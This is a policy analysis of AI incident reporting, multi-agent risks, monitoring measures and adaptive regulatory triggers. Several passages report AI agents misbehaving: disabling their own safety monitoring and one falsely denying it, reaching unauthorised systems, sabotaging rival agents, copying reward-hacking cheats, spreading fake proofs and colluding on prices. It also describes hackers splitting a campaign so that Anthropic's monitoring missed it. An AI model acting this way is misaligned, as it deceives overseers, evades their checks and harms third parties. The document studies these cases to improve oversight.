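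A strict reporting deadline would help prevent a delay of about three months if the developer notices a breach immediately but doesn't report it. California's 15-day deadline and the EU code's deadlines both run from when the developer learns of the incident, so they would have little effect if the developer finds the breach much later in old logs. In that case, the developer needs better detection.

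Neither California's nor the EU's incident reporting system is designed to alert foreign governments. California's office may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the US federal government, but the law doesn't mention other countries. The EU's reports go to European authorities. Even a shared G7 reporting system would need a way to warn non-members such as Australia.

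By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). The public therefore learned of many of them months late, but still sooner than any US law would have required. The cases may cluster in May and June because the agents behaved worst then, or because the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to search those months most thoroughly.

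Four days later OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026). This is close to the deception that California's law covers. But OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, and a developer that accepted that explanation could conclude that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. Because the developer makes that judgement first, the state may never see the cases the developer rules out.

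### Seven proposed changes

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that independent experts investigate them, or that the industry learns from them. It recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents during training, testing and internal use;
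3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to attribute actions to agents;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of reporting;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

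The near-miss proposal could overwhelm the office that receives the reports. Paper Notes' summary of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives an estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful event. It also cites hospital figures in which 82% of safety events cause no injury, 18% cause minor injury and fewer than 1% cause serious injury. By those figures, harmless events outnumber harmful ones by only four or five to one. An office that received 20 reports of harm a year could therefore expect between about 90 and 6,000 near misses, and the two extremes would require very different staffing.

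A narrower rule would reduce the problem. Developers could file a full report on each case in which an agent reached a system whose owner had not agreed to take part, and submit only totals for attempts that their safeguards blocked. The German wiki case and Anthropic's three incidents would each need a full report. The totals would still show whether blocked attempts were becoming more common.

Including test incidents in the reports could penalise the developers that test most thoroughly. Tests are supposed to provoke bad behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute recorded 17 unsanctioned actions in its own cyber tests, which allowed internet access and turned off misuse filters. If every such action counted against a developer, the easiest way to improve its record would be to run less demanding tests. California excludes deception that a test is designed to provoke, which is a sensible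 model provided the exclusion ends when the agent affects somebody outside the test.

Independent investigation is harder to provide because few people can do it. METR published its findings about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the hack, and its investigation was narrow. Nineteen investigations of that length, one after another, would take nearly two years. GovAI limits the requirement to sufficiently serious cases. A regulator should decide which cases qualify, because a company has an obvious reason to consider its own failures minor. The investigators would also need the right to examine the company's decisions, which METR and Redwood had agreed to leave out.

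*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) supports safe harbours for companies that report incidents, because developers are reluctant to disclose information that could increase their legal exposure. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, and a lawyer would probably advise a company facing such an investigation to say as little as possible. But broad safe harbours could deprive victims of compensation and let a company escape liability by reporting the incident promptly.

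A compromise would bar courts from using the report as evidence against the company, but still let victims sue over the conduct it describes using other evidence. The company could lose this protection if it reported late or left out important facts. The EU offers less protection. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't prevent a regulator from acting on the report.

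The data proposal would reduce privacy, as any collection of agents' logs does. But without a rule, the evidence can disappear before anybody knows it matters. SAFE, a proposal backed by more than 120 organisations, lists nine kinds of evidence to keep, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and human approvals, according to TinyFish. A fixed retention period with restricted access would limit the intrusion. The period would have to be fairly long, since in late July Anthropic needed records from April.

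### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose better monitoring and new reporting laws both work. The number of reported incidents will rise, and newspapers may conclude that agents have become more dangerous. The number of reports depends on three things:

$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{true incidents} \times \text{share detected} \times \text{share reported}$$

The figures below are invented.

| | True incidents | Share detected | Share reported | Reports |
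|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| Second year, better reporting | 100 | 60% | 70% | 42 |
| Second year, worse reporting | 200 | 30% | 30% | 18 |

The number of reports can more than double because reporting improved, even if agents cause as many incidents as before. It can also fall by 10% while true incidents double, if reporting gets worse. A government that tightened its rules whenever reports rose would act in the first case, when incidents had not increased, and not in the second, when they had doubled. This policy would also give companies a reason to detect fewer incidents.

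A monitor needs separate estimates of the share of incidents a developer detects and the share of detected incidents it reports. The monitor can estimate detection by planting known breaches in test logs and counting how many the developer finds. To estimate reporting, it can inspect a sample of the developer's internal records and check how many qualifying incidents reached the authority.

A monitoring body can also estimate the total number of incidents by comparing independent sources. Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents, outside researchers find 15, and six appear on both lists. The developer reported six of the researchers' 15, or 40%. If it also reported 40% of all incidents, there were about 50 in total. This method works only if an incident's chance of appearing on one list does not depend on whether it is on the other. Spectacular incidents are likely to appear on both lists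 and quiet ones may appear on neither, so the true total is probably higher than 50.

If California added near misses to SB 53, the number of reports could rise several times over in the first year, even if agents caused no more harm than before. The state should publish near misses separately and keep counting incidents under the old definition for a few years. It should also publish the number of agent tasks where it can, so that others can calculate how often incidents occur per task.

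Press-based databases can fill some of the gaps. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses AI to summarise and classify news coverage. Its entry on the Hugging Face case, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026), covers both the hack and a bill that would let US officials shut down dangerous models. The monitor doesn't depend on a company's willingness to report, and it covers countries with no reporting law. Under the EU code, companies must also watch the media and incident databases for signs of serious incidents involving their models, so a press report can lead to an official report.

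But these databases can't include an incident that no journalist or researcher has heard about. The Medicare breach happened in June and the government learned of it in September, so a search of the June news would have found nothing. News coverage also favours famous companies and dramatic stories. A rise in entries may simply mean that more journalists are covering AI.

*OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2025) records a case in which OpenAI postponed a release and nothing harmful happened. OECD's monitor included it because the model could plausibly have led to harm. The entry is useful for tracking concerns, but it would inflate a count of harmful events because the delay was a precaution. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the older AI Incident Database had more than 2,000 reports of harm from AI systems already in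 use as of 2024, but it didn't track near misses.

### What aviation achieves

Advocates of incident reporting often point to aviation. According to TinyFish, pilots in the United States can send safety reports to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing them. This keeps learning from incidents separate from punishing the people involved. International rules also provide for accident investigations aimed at improving safety.

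Even so, aviation loses a lot of information. In *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* (Lampert, 2026), Mark Searle, safety director of the airline association IATA, says investigators publish final reports for only about half of the accidents they investigate under international rules. The reports are generally due within a year. Searle sees no sign of improvement.

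Smaller events often go unreported. Australian Aviation's *ATSB finds major gap in aerial firefighting incident reporting* (2026) describes a survey by Australia's transport safety bureau in which 91 of 149 firefighting pilots (61%) had experienced an incident between 2017 and 2022, but only 52 (35%) had reported one. If those 52 are all among the 91, 57% of the pilots who had an incident reported at least one. The share of incidents reported could be lower, because a pilot who had five and reported one counts as having reported.

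The 57% and one-half figures can't be multiplied to estimate the share of incidents aviation learns from, because they cover different events. The survey covers a small, unusually risky kind of flying, while Searle's figure covers accidents serious enough for a formal investigation. But both figures are reasons not to assume that a reporting duty will produce nearly complete data. A reporting system for AI incidents that matched them would miss a large share of events.

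Incidents are harder to detect in AI than in aviation, since six bad runs among 141,006 are easier to overlook than a plane crash. But a developer that keeps its logs can search them again when it learns what to look for, as Anthropic did, whereas a pilot reporting an old near miss has to remember it.

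## Watching how agents affect one another

Most tests and records cover one agent at a time, and an agent can do well on all of them but still cause problems when it interacts with others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) showed this with two versions of a model trained to drive. One had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and the other the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Each model was correct in its own country, but on the same simulated road they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

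People can exploit the same weakness. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and pass them to other copies of Claude (Anderson, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*). Anthropic's monitoring missed the campaign because each subtask looked acceptable.

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by what the agents are trying to do. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it, as the two drivers did. In conflict, their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate where people want them to compete, such as on price. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, including "network effects", which covers both errors that pass from agent to agent and errors that similar agents make independently. A monitor has to distinguish between these errors, because disconnecting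 the agents stops only the ones that spread.

### Agents whose goals clash

Suppose the candle firm has one agent that keeps at least 200 boxes in stock and another that cancels spending it classes as unnecessary. Each agent would pass its own tests, but together the first would order boxes, the second would cancel the order, and the first would order again.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a much more hostile case. Researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program, but gave each a different target language and did not mention the other two. Over four hours, agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force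 or were still unsettled when time ran out. The stronger models often locked the others out before negotiating, so their truces did not simply reflect better behavior.

Anthropic based the experiment on something it had seen in real use, but designed it to produce a clash. A company could measure how common clashes are by counting how often one of its agents reverses another's action.

### Agents that copy one another

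In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from their teammates. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design, main outcome and analysis in writing before each one. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the bad test, or it could cheat by deliberately writing code that produced the wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually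 labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

These results all come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

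Catching a cheat therefore gave only partial protection if other agents could still read it. Early warnings worked better. When the record contained one teammate's unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did so after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did so after two. But when the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

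Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, no agent cheated.

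### How far the cheating result reaches

The experiments with the shared record are good evidence of cause and effect because Vaid changed one feature at a time. The 44% and 2% figures are weaker evidence because Vaid chose where the first cheater sat but not who cheated later, and because seeing honest teammates fail also made agents somewhat more likely to cheat.

The 94% figure is weak evidence of how often agents cheat on real tasks, most of which have an honest solution. In these experiments, no agent could pass every test without cheating. About four-fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, every task involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. One sentence in the instructions also had a large effect. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without an example to copy.

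The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That result may not hold for Anthropic's models in general, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

A Google DeepMind case study from September 2026 shows that cheating can start among agents without anyone planting it. Researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures and a shared library. One agent found a flaw in the software that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread through the remaining open problems in 27 minutes, as the technology site tbreak reported. Some agents audited the fakes, warned others and filed complaints, but nobody was monitoring the complaint box, according to skybrian in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing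 in autonomous research swarms*. This single case shows that cheating can spread this way, but not how often it does. Agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident also cited their peers' behavior as a reason to continue.

Tests of single agents can help predict copying, although according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) such tests cannot predict the dangers of groups. Many of Vaid's experiments showed one live agent a prepared record, which a developer could easily do before release. Predicting how far the copied behaviour would spread is much harder, because that also depends on which agents read which others' work.

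### Many agents that depend on one model

Agents can fail together without communicating. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they all flooded it with requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. In a pricing experiment, agents that were each supposed to maximise their own profit matched prices to the penny through a public list, even after researchers removed every direct channel between them. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and use different companies' models.

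Suppose 1,000 firms use purchasing agents that each have a 1% chance of misreading a new kind of discount. If the errors are independent, about ten firms overpay, and rarely more than 20. If all the agents use the same model and misread the same discounts, there is a 99% chance that nobody overpays and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten firms in both cases, so a monitor that recorded only the average error rate would miss the difference.

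Staufer and colleagues warn that reliance on the GPT, Claude and Gemini families creates possible single points of failure through outages, price changes and updates that make a model less safe. Nine of the 30 agents in their Index let customers choose among suppliers, and *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026), which draws on talks by practitioners, finds that industrial systems typically combine several models. Using several models helps with outages and price changes, but less with mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A firm that uses one company's model to check another's may therefore get less protection than it expects.

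### What a monitor could record

Four measures follow from these mechanisms.

| Measure | What to record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of suppliers | Share of agents that depend on each model, with a separate figure for those that can make payments or take other risky actions | Some products choose the model automatically, so the customer may not know which one it uses |
| Connections between agents | Which agents read one another's output or change the same files | Agents may connect through public websites |
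| Correlated errors | How often different agents fail on the same task | Hard tasks cause shared failures anyway |
| Speed of spread | Time from the first faulty agent to the tenth and the hundredth, and the time operators need to disconnect them | The logs must show what each agent had read |

To track how agents are connected, Hammond and colleagues suggest measuring what share of interactions take place between AI systems, whether agents form clusters, and which agents are most central. A fault in an agent matters more if 500 other agents read its output than if none do.

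Correlated errors need the most careful interpretation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models' errors look correlated depends on how one assumes independent models would behave. Suppose two models each fail 20% of tasks. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail the same task 4% of the time. But suppose a fifth of the tasks are hard, and each model fails 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Each still fails 20% overall, but both fail on 13% of tasks, even if the models have nothing in common. A monitor should therefore compare models on tasks of similar difficulty before attributing shared failures to a shared supplier.

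Timing helps to show whether agents copied a fault from one another or got it from a model they share. A copied fault starts in one place and spreads between connected agents, while a fault in a shared model can appear in unconnected firms at the same time, perhaps just after an update.

### A worked example of spread

Suppose 64 purchasing agents have started splitting large orders to avoid the $200 approval limit. Each writes the trick into notes that five other agents read. If 10% of those readers copy it, each faulty agent affects 0.5 others on average. If 30% copy it, each affects 1.5. This average is usually called *R*:

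$$R = \text{agents that read the notes} \times \text{chance that each copies}$$

After *n* steps, the number of newly affected agents is $64 \times R^n$.

| Step | New faulty agents, *R* = 0.5 | New faulty agents, *R* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 64 | 64 |
| 1 | 32 | 96 |
| 2 | 16 | 144 |
| 3 | 8 | 216 |
| 4 | 4 | 324 |
| 5 | 2 | 486 |
| Total | 126 | 1,330 |

With *R* below 1, the fault dies out, and the total approaches $64/(1-R)$, or 128 agents here. With *R* above 1, it keeps spreading until there are no unaffected agents left to pick it up. Cutting the number of readers from five to three would reduce an *R* of 1.5 to 0.9. The fault would then die out, but only after reaching about 640 agents, so a fault can still spread widely when *R* is just below 1.

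*R* does not measure how fast an effect spreads. If each step takes a day, the effect reaches the 1,330 agents within five days, which gives people time to respond. If each step takes a minute, only an automatic control could help.

Vaid's networks give a rough idea of real values of *R*. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating grew by about 40% a round. That growth rate isn't exactly *R*, because an agent could cheat in several rounds and a few cheated without seeing a cheat. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Nobody cheated on the second problem, so a monitor would need separate estimates for different tasks and ways of connecting agents, rather than a single *R* for each model.

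### How financial supervision compares

Bank supervisors know this kind of problem well. A bank that looks sound may fail because another bank can't repay it, so supervisors require banks to report the large loans they make to other banks. If Bank A has lent Bank B $100 million, the supervisor knows that A could directly lose at most that amount if B failed.

A connection between agents has no set figure for how much damage it could cause. An agent that reads a bad note might ignore it or place 1,000 bad orders, and only the agent's permissions limit the damage. The connection may also last only seconds and involve no contract. Anderson describes copies of Mythos 5 coordinating through public code repositories during the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A register of business relationships would not have listed that link.

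Financial authorities haven't solved the problem for AI either. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates their work internationally, surveyed its members in early 2025. Fewer than half of the authorities that responded collected monitoring data on AI every year, and none did so more often. The board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) also found that no direct measure of interactions between AI models was available. It suggested substitutes, such as counting how many institutions use each widely used model. Many AI suppliers are outside financial supervision, so an authority may have to learn about them from the banks they serve.

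The comparison works better for dependence on suppliers. In the UK, third parties implemented 33% of AI uses in financial services in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The FSB also cites research that links ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price swings. That research concerns people who trade with a chatbot's help, but an outage would also stop any agents that used the same model.

The FSB has since taken steps to manage this dependence. In June 2026 it consulted on draft AI practices that ask financial institutions to manage supply-chain and concentration risks, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. The practices are not meant as an international standard. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, urged financial institutions to ensure that critical outside suppliers are resilient (FSB, 2026).

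### Whether agents from different organisations interact yet

In an essay for the G7's 2026 summit, Kenddrick Chan, Chris Alden and Corneliu Bjola compare agents to thousands of self-driving vehicles on roads without shared traffic rules. They argue that the danger comes much more from how the vehicles interact than from any one faulty vehicle. A sceptic could reply that most agents still work inside one organisation, with tools its staff have chosen, which limits their contact with outside agents.

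The available evidence mostly supports the sceptic. At the end of 2025, only six of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' Index, all of them business platforms, supported Agent2Agent, a common standard for messages between agents. Customers of those platforms may not be using it to reach other companies' agents. In August 2026 Anthropic still described true multi-agent systems as "in their infancy".

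One exception is Moltbook, a social network built for AI agents, which Mohanty (2026) cites in *Governing AI Agents* as an early case of agents interacting in ways that people had not fully anticipated. Agents also communicated outside the organisations that ran them through the German wiki and the public code repositories, but in both cases they were communicating with agents from the same developer. These two cases are stronger evidence that agents can connect in unplanned ways than that a large population of agents from different developers already exists.

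A group of agents can be large and harmful even when it works inside one organisation, as OpenAI's 1,200 agents showed. The company that runs such a group is best placed to watch its connections because it holds the logs. An international monitor could usefully start with dependence on a shared model, which already crosses borders even if the agents never exchange a message. It could also repeat every year the count of agents that support Agent2Agent, and begin tracking connections between organisations if that number rose well above six in 30.

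## Turning monitoring results into changed rules

If next year's count found that 20 of 30 agents supported Agent2Agent, the monitor would publish a higher number, but no rule would change unless somebody had a duty to respond. The US road-safety agency has done a series of studies on how its past rules worked, but the staff researchers interviewed knew of no case in which the agency had used a study to adjust a rule. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) calls this "learning without changing".

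### Planned adaptation

Planned adaptation requires an authority to commit in advance to re-examining a rule and to make a systematic effort to gather new evidence in time for the review. A government that scraps rules to cut red tape, without studying what they achieved, meets neither requirement.

McCray and colleagues looked for planned adaptation in 32 US initiatives, most of them in environmental, health and safety regulation. Only five qualified: air pollution limits, aircraft safety, drug safety and two sets of nutrition standards. Six of the rejected cases were official promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any of the reviews took place. The search was informal and covered one country, so there may be more than five. Even so, the unconfirmed reviews are a reason to doubt any AI law that can adapt only through a promised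 review.

The air pollution programme is the most developed of the five. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits every five years. The agency often ran late, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued, but the reviews did change the rules. The limit on airborne particles originally covered all suspended matter. As evidence accumulated that smaller particles do more harm, the agency moved the limit to particles under 10 micrometres and later added one for those under 2.5. The scheduled reviews also gave Congress a reason to fund a ten-year research programme, which was timed to inform them.

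All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. The clearest case is air accidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates while a different agency certifies aircraft. Congress made the Board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the Board's recommendations. The Board can't order changes, yet the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80% of its 10,000-plus recommendations. An international monitor without legal powers could therefore still have influence, although the Board works within one country, whose legislature can force the regulator to act.

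### Reviews, expiry dates, annexes and triggers

A scheduled review is the simplest method, but its date isn't tied to changes in the technology. An expiry date is stricter, because the rule lapses unless somebody renews it. Expiry dates are safer for permissions than for restrictions. If the candle firm's $200 approval limit expires, its agent can spend freely. If the agent's permission to spend expires, it can only read catalogues until the owner renews that permission.

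A technical annex holds the numbers and lists that are likely to go out of date. The legislature sets the main duties and lets a smaller body amend the annex, so that changing a figure from $200 to $150 doesn't require a new law.

A trigger is a measured condition, agreed in advance, that requires a stated response. DO-330, a standard for the tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft software, is a well-developed example. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the standard defines which changes to a tool require a new qualification, and the applicant has to prove that a change is harmless. A similar rule for agents might require a new assessment when a firm connects an agent to the company card, but not when it connects the agent to a new supplier's catalogue.

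US medical regulators take a related approach to AI that keeps learning. In a Predetermined Change Control Plan, the manufacturer specifies in advance how its product may change after clearance, as *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) explains. Changes within the plan can go ahead without a new approval.

Triggers for changing AI rules are rare. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top adaptability mark only to countries whose review process includes triggers based on specific technological advances. By the strict standard in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, no current AI governance document states the conditions under which it stops being valid.

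### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* combines scheduled reviews with limits that its members can adjust. *Article 6*, published by the UN Environment Programme, requires member countries to assess the treaty's controls at least every four years. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts to report on the science, environmental effects, technology and costs. The countries then decide what to do.

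For chemicals already on the treaty's lists, the countries can then tighten the limits without a new treaty:

1. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting.
2. The countries try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after members receive official notice.

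The original treaty required developed countries to halve their consumption of CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. After adjustments in 1990 and 1992, they had to end it by 1996, apart from essential uses and some production for developing countries.

Under the earlier voting rule, a majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. An amendment recorded by UNEP replaced this condition with the two separate majorities. A similar condition based on computing power would give one country a veto over AI rules, since the US accounts for 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the United Nations report.

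Adding a new chemical is much slower, because each country has to ratify the change. The European Commission's *Considerations on Expedited Procedures for Listing New Ozone-Depleting Substances as Controlled Substances* (2003) found that three of the first four amendments took 26 months to enter into force, and applied only to countries that had ratified them. More than three years after members agreed to control bromochloromethane, 46 of 184 had ratified the change. Experts urged action on n-propyl bromide in 1997, but it was still not listed in 2003. Such delays give manufacturers time to build a market for a new chemical and organize a lobby to protect it.

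An AI agreement that copied only the adjustment procedure would have the same weakness. Members could quickly lower a limit on agents' unauthorised spending, but might need years to cover a danger that nobody had listed, such as agents copying one another's cheating. Other environmental treaties offer a better model for adding new items. In eight of those compared in the European Commission report, additions take effect for every member that doesn't opt out.

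The Protocol also had advantages that AI governance lacks. Its members had already agreed to a binding treaty, and they could measure compliance in tonnes.

### What the European Commission can change in the AI Act

*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) lists several ways to update the Act, including periodic reviews and delegated acts, which let the Commission amend specified parts of the law. As adopted in 2024, the Act allows the Commission to add uses to the high-risk list and to change the training computation threshold, initially 10^25 operations, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block a change by objecting within three months.

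This power has a limit much like the Montreal Protocol's. The Commission can add new uses only within areas already on the list, such as employment and education. Office purchasing isn't one of them, so classing agents like the candle firm's as high-risk would require new legislation, even if they began causing serious losses.

The 2024 text also requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of high-risk and banned uses need changing, but no finding obliges it to change them. A panel of scientists set up under the Act, separate from the UN's, can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The Commission may then investigate, but doesn't have to. So although developers take on duties when a model crosses the computing threshold, the Act has no trigger that would force the Commission to move that threshold.

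### A trigger for purchasing agents

The trigger below is invented, as are its figures. It would apply to each version of a purchasing agent that small firms use.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of test orders in which the agent spends beyond its authority |
| Threshold | 1 order in 300 |
| Required confidence | 95%, which means at least 16 breaches in 3,000 test orders |
| Decision-maker | The national regulator, using results from a laboratory it doesn't control |
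| Response | The ordering tool holds every order by that version until a person approves it |
| Appeal | The developer can demand a retest and take the result to a tribunal, but the response stays in force meanwhile |
| Lifting | Two new tests in a row with no more than four breaches each |

The threshold depends on the cost of approving an order and the average loss from an unauthorised one. If someone earning $30 an hour takes one minute to approve an order, each approval costs 50 cents. If an unauthorised order loses the firm $150 on average, approving every order saves money once more than one in 300 is unauthorised, assuming people catch every unauthorised order. If they miss half, the break-even point is one in 150.

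An agent exactly at the threshold would commit ten breaches in 3,000 orders on average, but could easily commit eight or 13 by chance. It would reach 16 only about 5% of the time, so 16 breaches are good evidence that the true rate is above the threshold. Similarly, four or fewer are good evidence that it is below.

Between five and 15 breaches, the test is inconclusive, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The agent keeps its freedom if the regulator must prove danger, but loses it if the developer must prove safety, as an applicant must under DO-330. The trigger above puts the burden on the regulator at first and on the developer once the response is in force.

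Requiring strong proof means missing some agents that exceed the threshold. If an agent broke its limits once in 200 orders, 50% more often than the threshold allows, this trigger would miss it more than half the time. A test of 30,000 orders would catch it more than 99% of the time. At the $1 a run assumed earlier, that test would cost $30,000 instead of $3,000, which is cheap for a product with thousands of users.

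Developers would also look for ways around the rule. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, describes companies that split systems into modules to stay below regulatory thresholds. Similarly, a developer could rename a failed agent and release it as a new version. The regulator could prevent this by applying the response to each successor until that successor passes the tests.

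*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that open-ended standards, which don't specify in advance what information must prompt action, may be preferable on balance. Such standards can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, while this trigger would miss an agent that stayed within budget but leaked the firm's bank details. But an authority with complete discretion can wait indefinitely. A regulator could have a few triggers for known problems and a general power to act on others. For less clear-cut indicators, a trigger could require the regulator to publish a decision with reasons by a set date, but leave the outcome open.

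### Who controls the companies' thresholds

The largest developers already have triggers of a kind. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI defined "High" and "Critical" levels of ability in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. It promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reached High, and during the development of one that reached Critical. Anthropic's policy that year tied stronger security and protections against misuse to its own capability thresholds, and Google DeepMind used "critical capability levels" for a similar purpose.

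These frameworks name an indicator, a threshold and a response, so they are more specific than most laws. They differ from the purchasing trigger mainly in that the company fills almost every role. Anthropic's board could change its 2025 policy after consulting a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's leaders made the decisions, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The United Nations report notes that developers define these thresholds without standardised tests or outside verification.

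The law has begun to restrict how companies make such changes, but not which changes they can make. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could still raise a threshold just before its next model would have crossed it, as long as it published its reasons afterwards.

### What false alarms cost

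Suppose regulators test 200 models, of which ten are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It raises eight correct alarms and 19 false ones, and misses two dangerous models. Safe models far outnumber dangerous ones, so only about 30% of the 27 alarms are correct, even though the test sounds fairly accurate.

The proportion of alarms that are right would rise with the number of dangerous models. If only one of the 200 models were dangerous, about 4% of alarms would be right, compared with 73% if 50 were dangerous. A regulator that finds most of its early alarms are false shouldn't conclude that the test will always be this unreliable.

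Whether 19 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the developer only has to test for another week, they are a nuisance. If each alarm causes a delay that costs the developer $10 million, the 27 alarms, eight of them correct, cost $270 million. Preventing the eight dangerous releases would justify that cost if each would have caused more than about $34 million of damage.

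A second test can help in two ways. The regulator can act only when both tests raise an alarm, or it can act when either does. These averages assume that the second test is as accurate as the first and that their errors are independent.

| When the regulator acts | Alarms | Correct alarms | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only test flags the model | 27 | 8 (30%) | 2 |
| Both tests flag it | 8.3 | 6.4 (77%) | 3.6 |
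| Either test flags it | 45.7 | 9.6 (21%) | 0.4 |

Requiring both tests to flag a model before restricting it removes most of the false alarms, but nearly doubles the number of dangerous models that get through. The better choice depends on the models that only one test flags. Only about one in 12 of these is dangerous, so restricting them is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model would do more than about 12 times as much damage as a restriction would. The regulator should probably wait for both tests when the risk is overspending on boxes, but one alarm should be enough when the risk is help with biological weapons.

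In practice, two tests are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model that recognises one as a test may recognise the other too. The second test should therefore use a different method, such as examining records of real use.

### When clear evidence comes too late

The UN's Scientific Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time it exists, the chance to act may have passed. Le Poidevin reported that Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, told Reuters that "AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". Triggers could help governments adapt, because officials would agree on a response before they needed it. They would do much less for scientific understanding, since a trigger's usefulness depends on the quality of its indicator.

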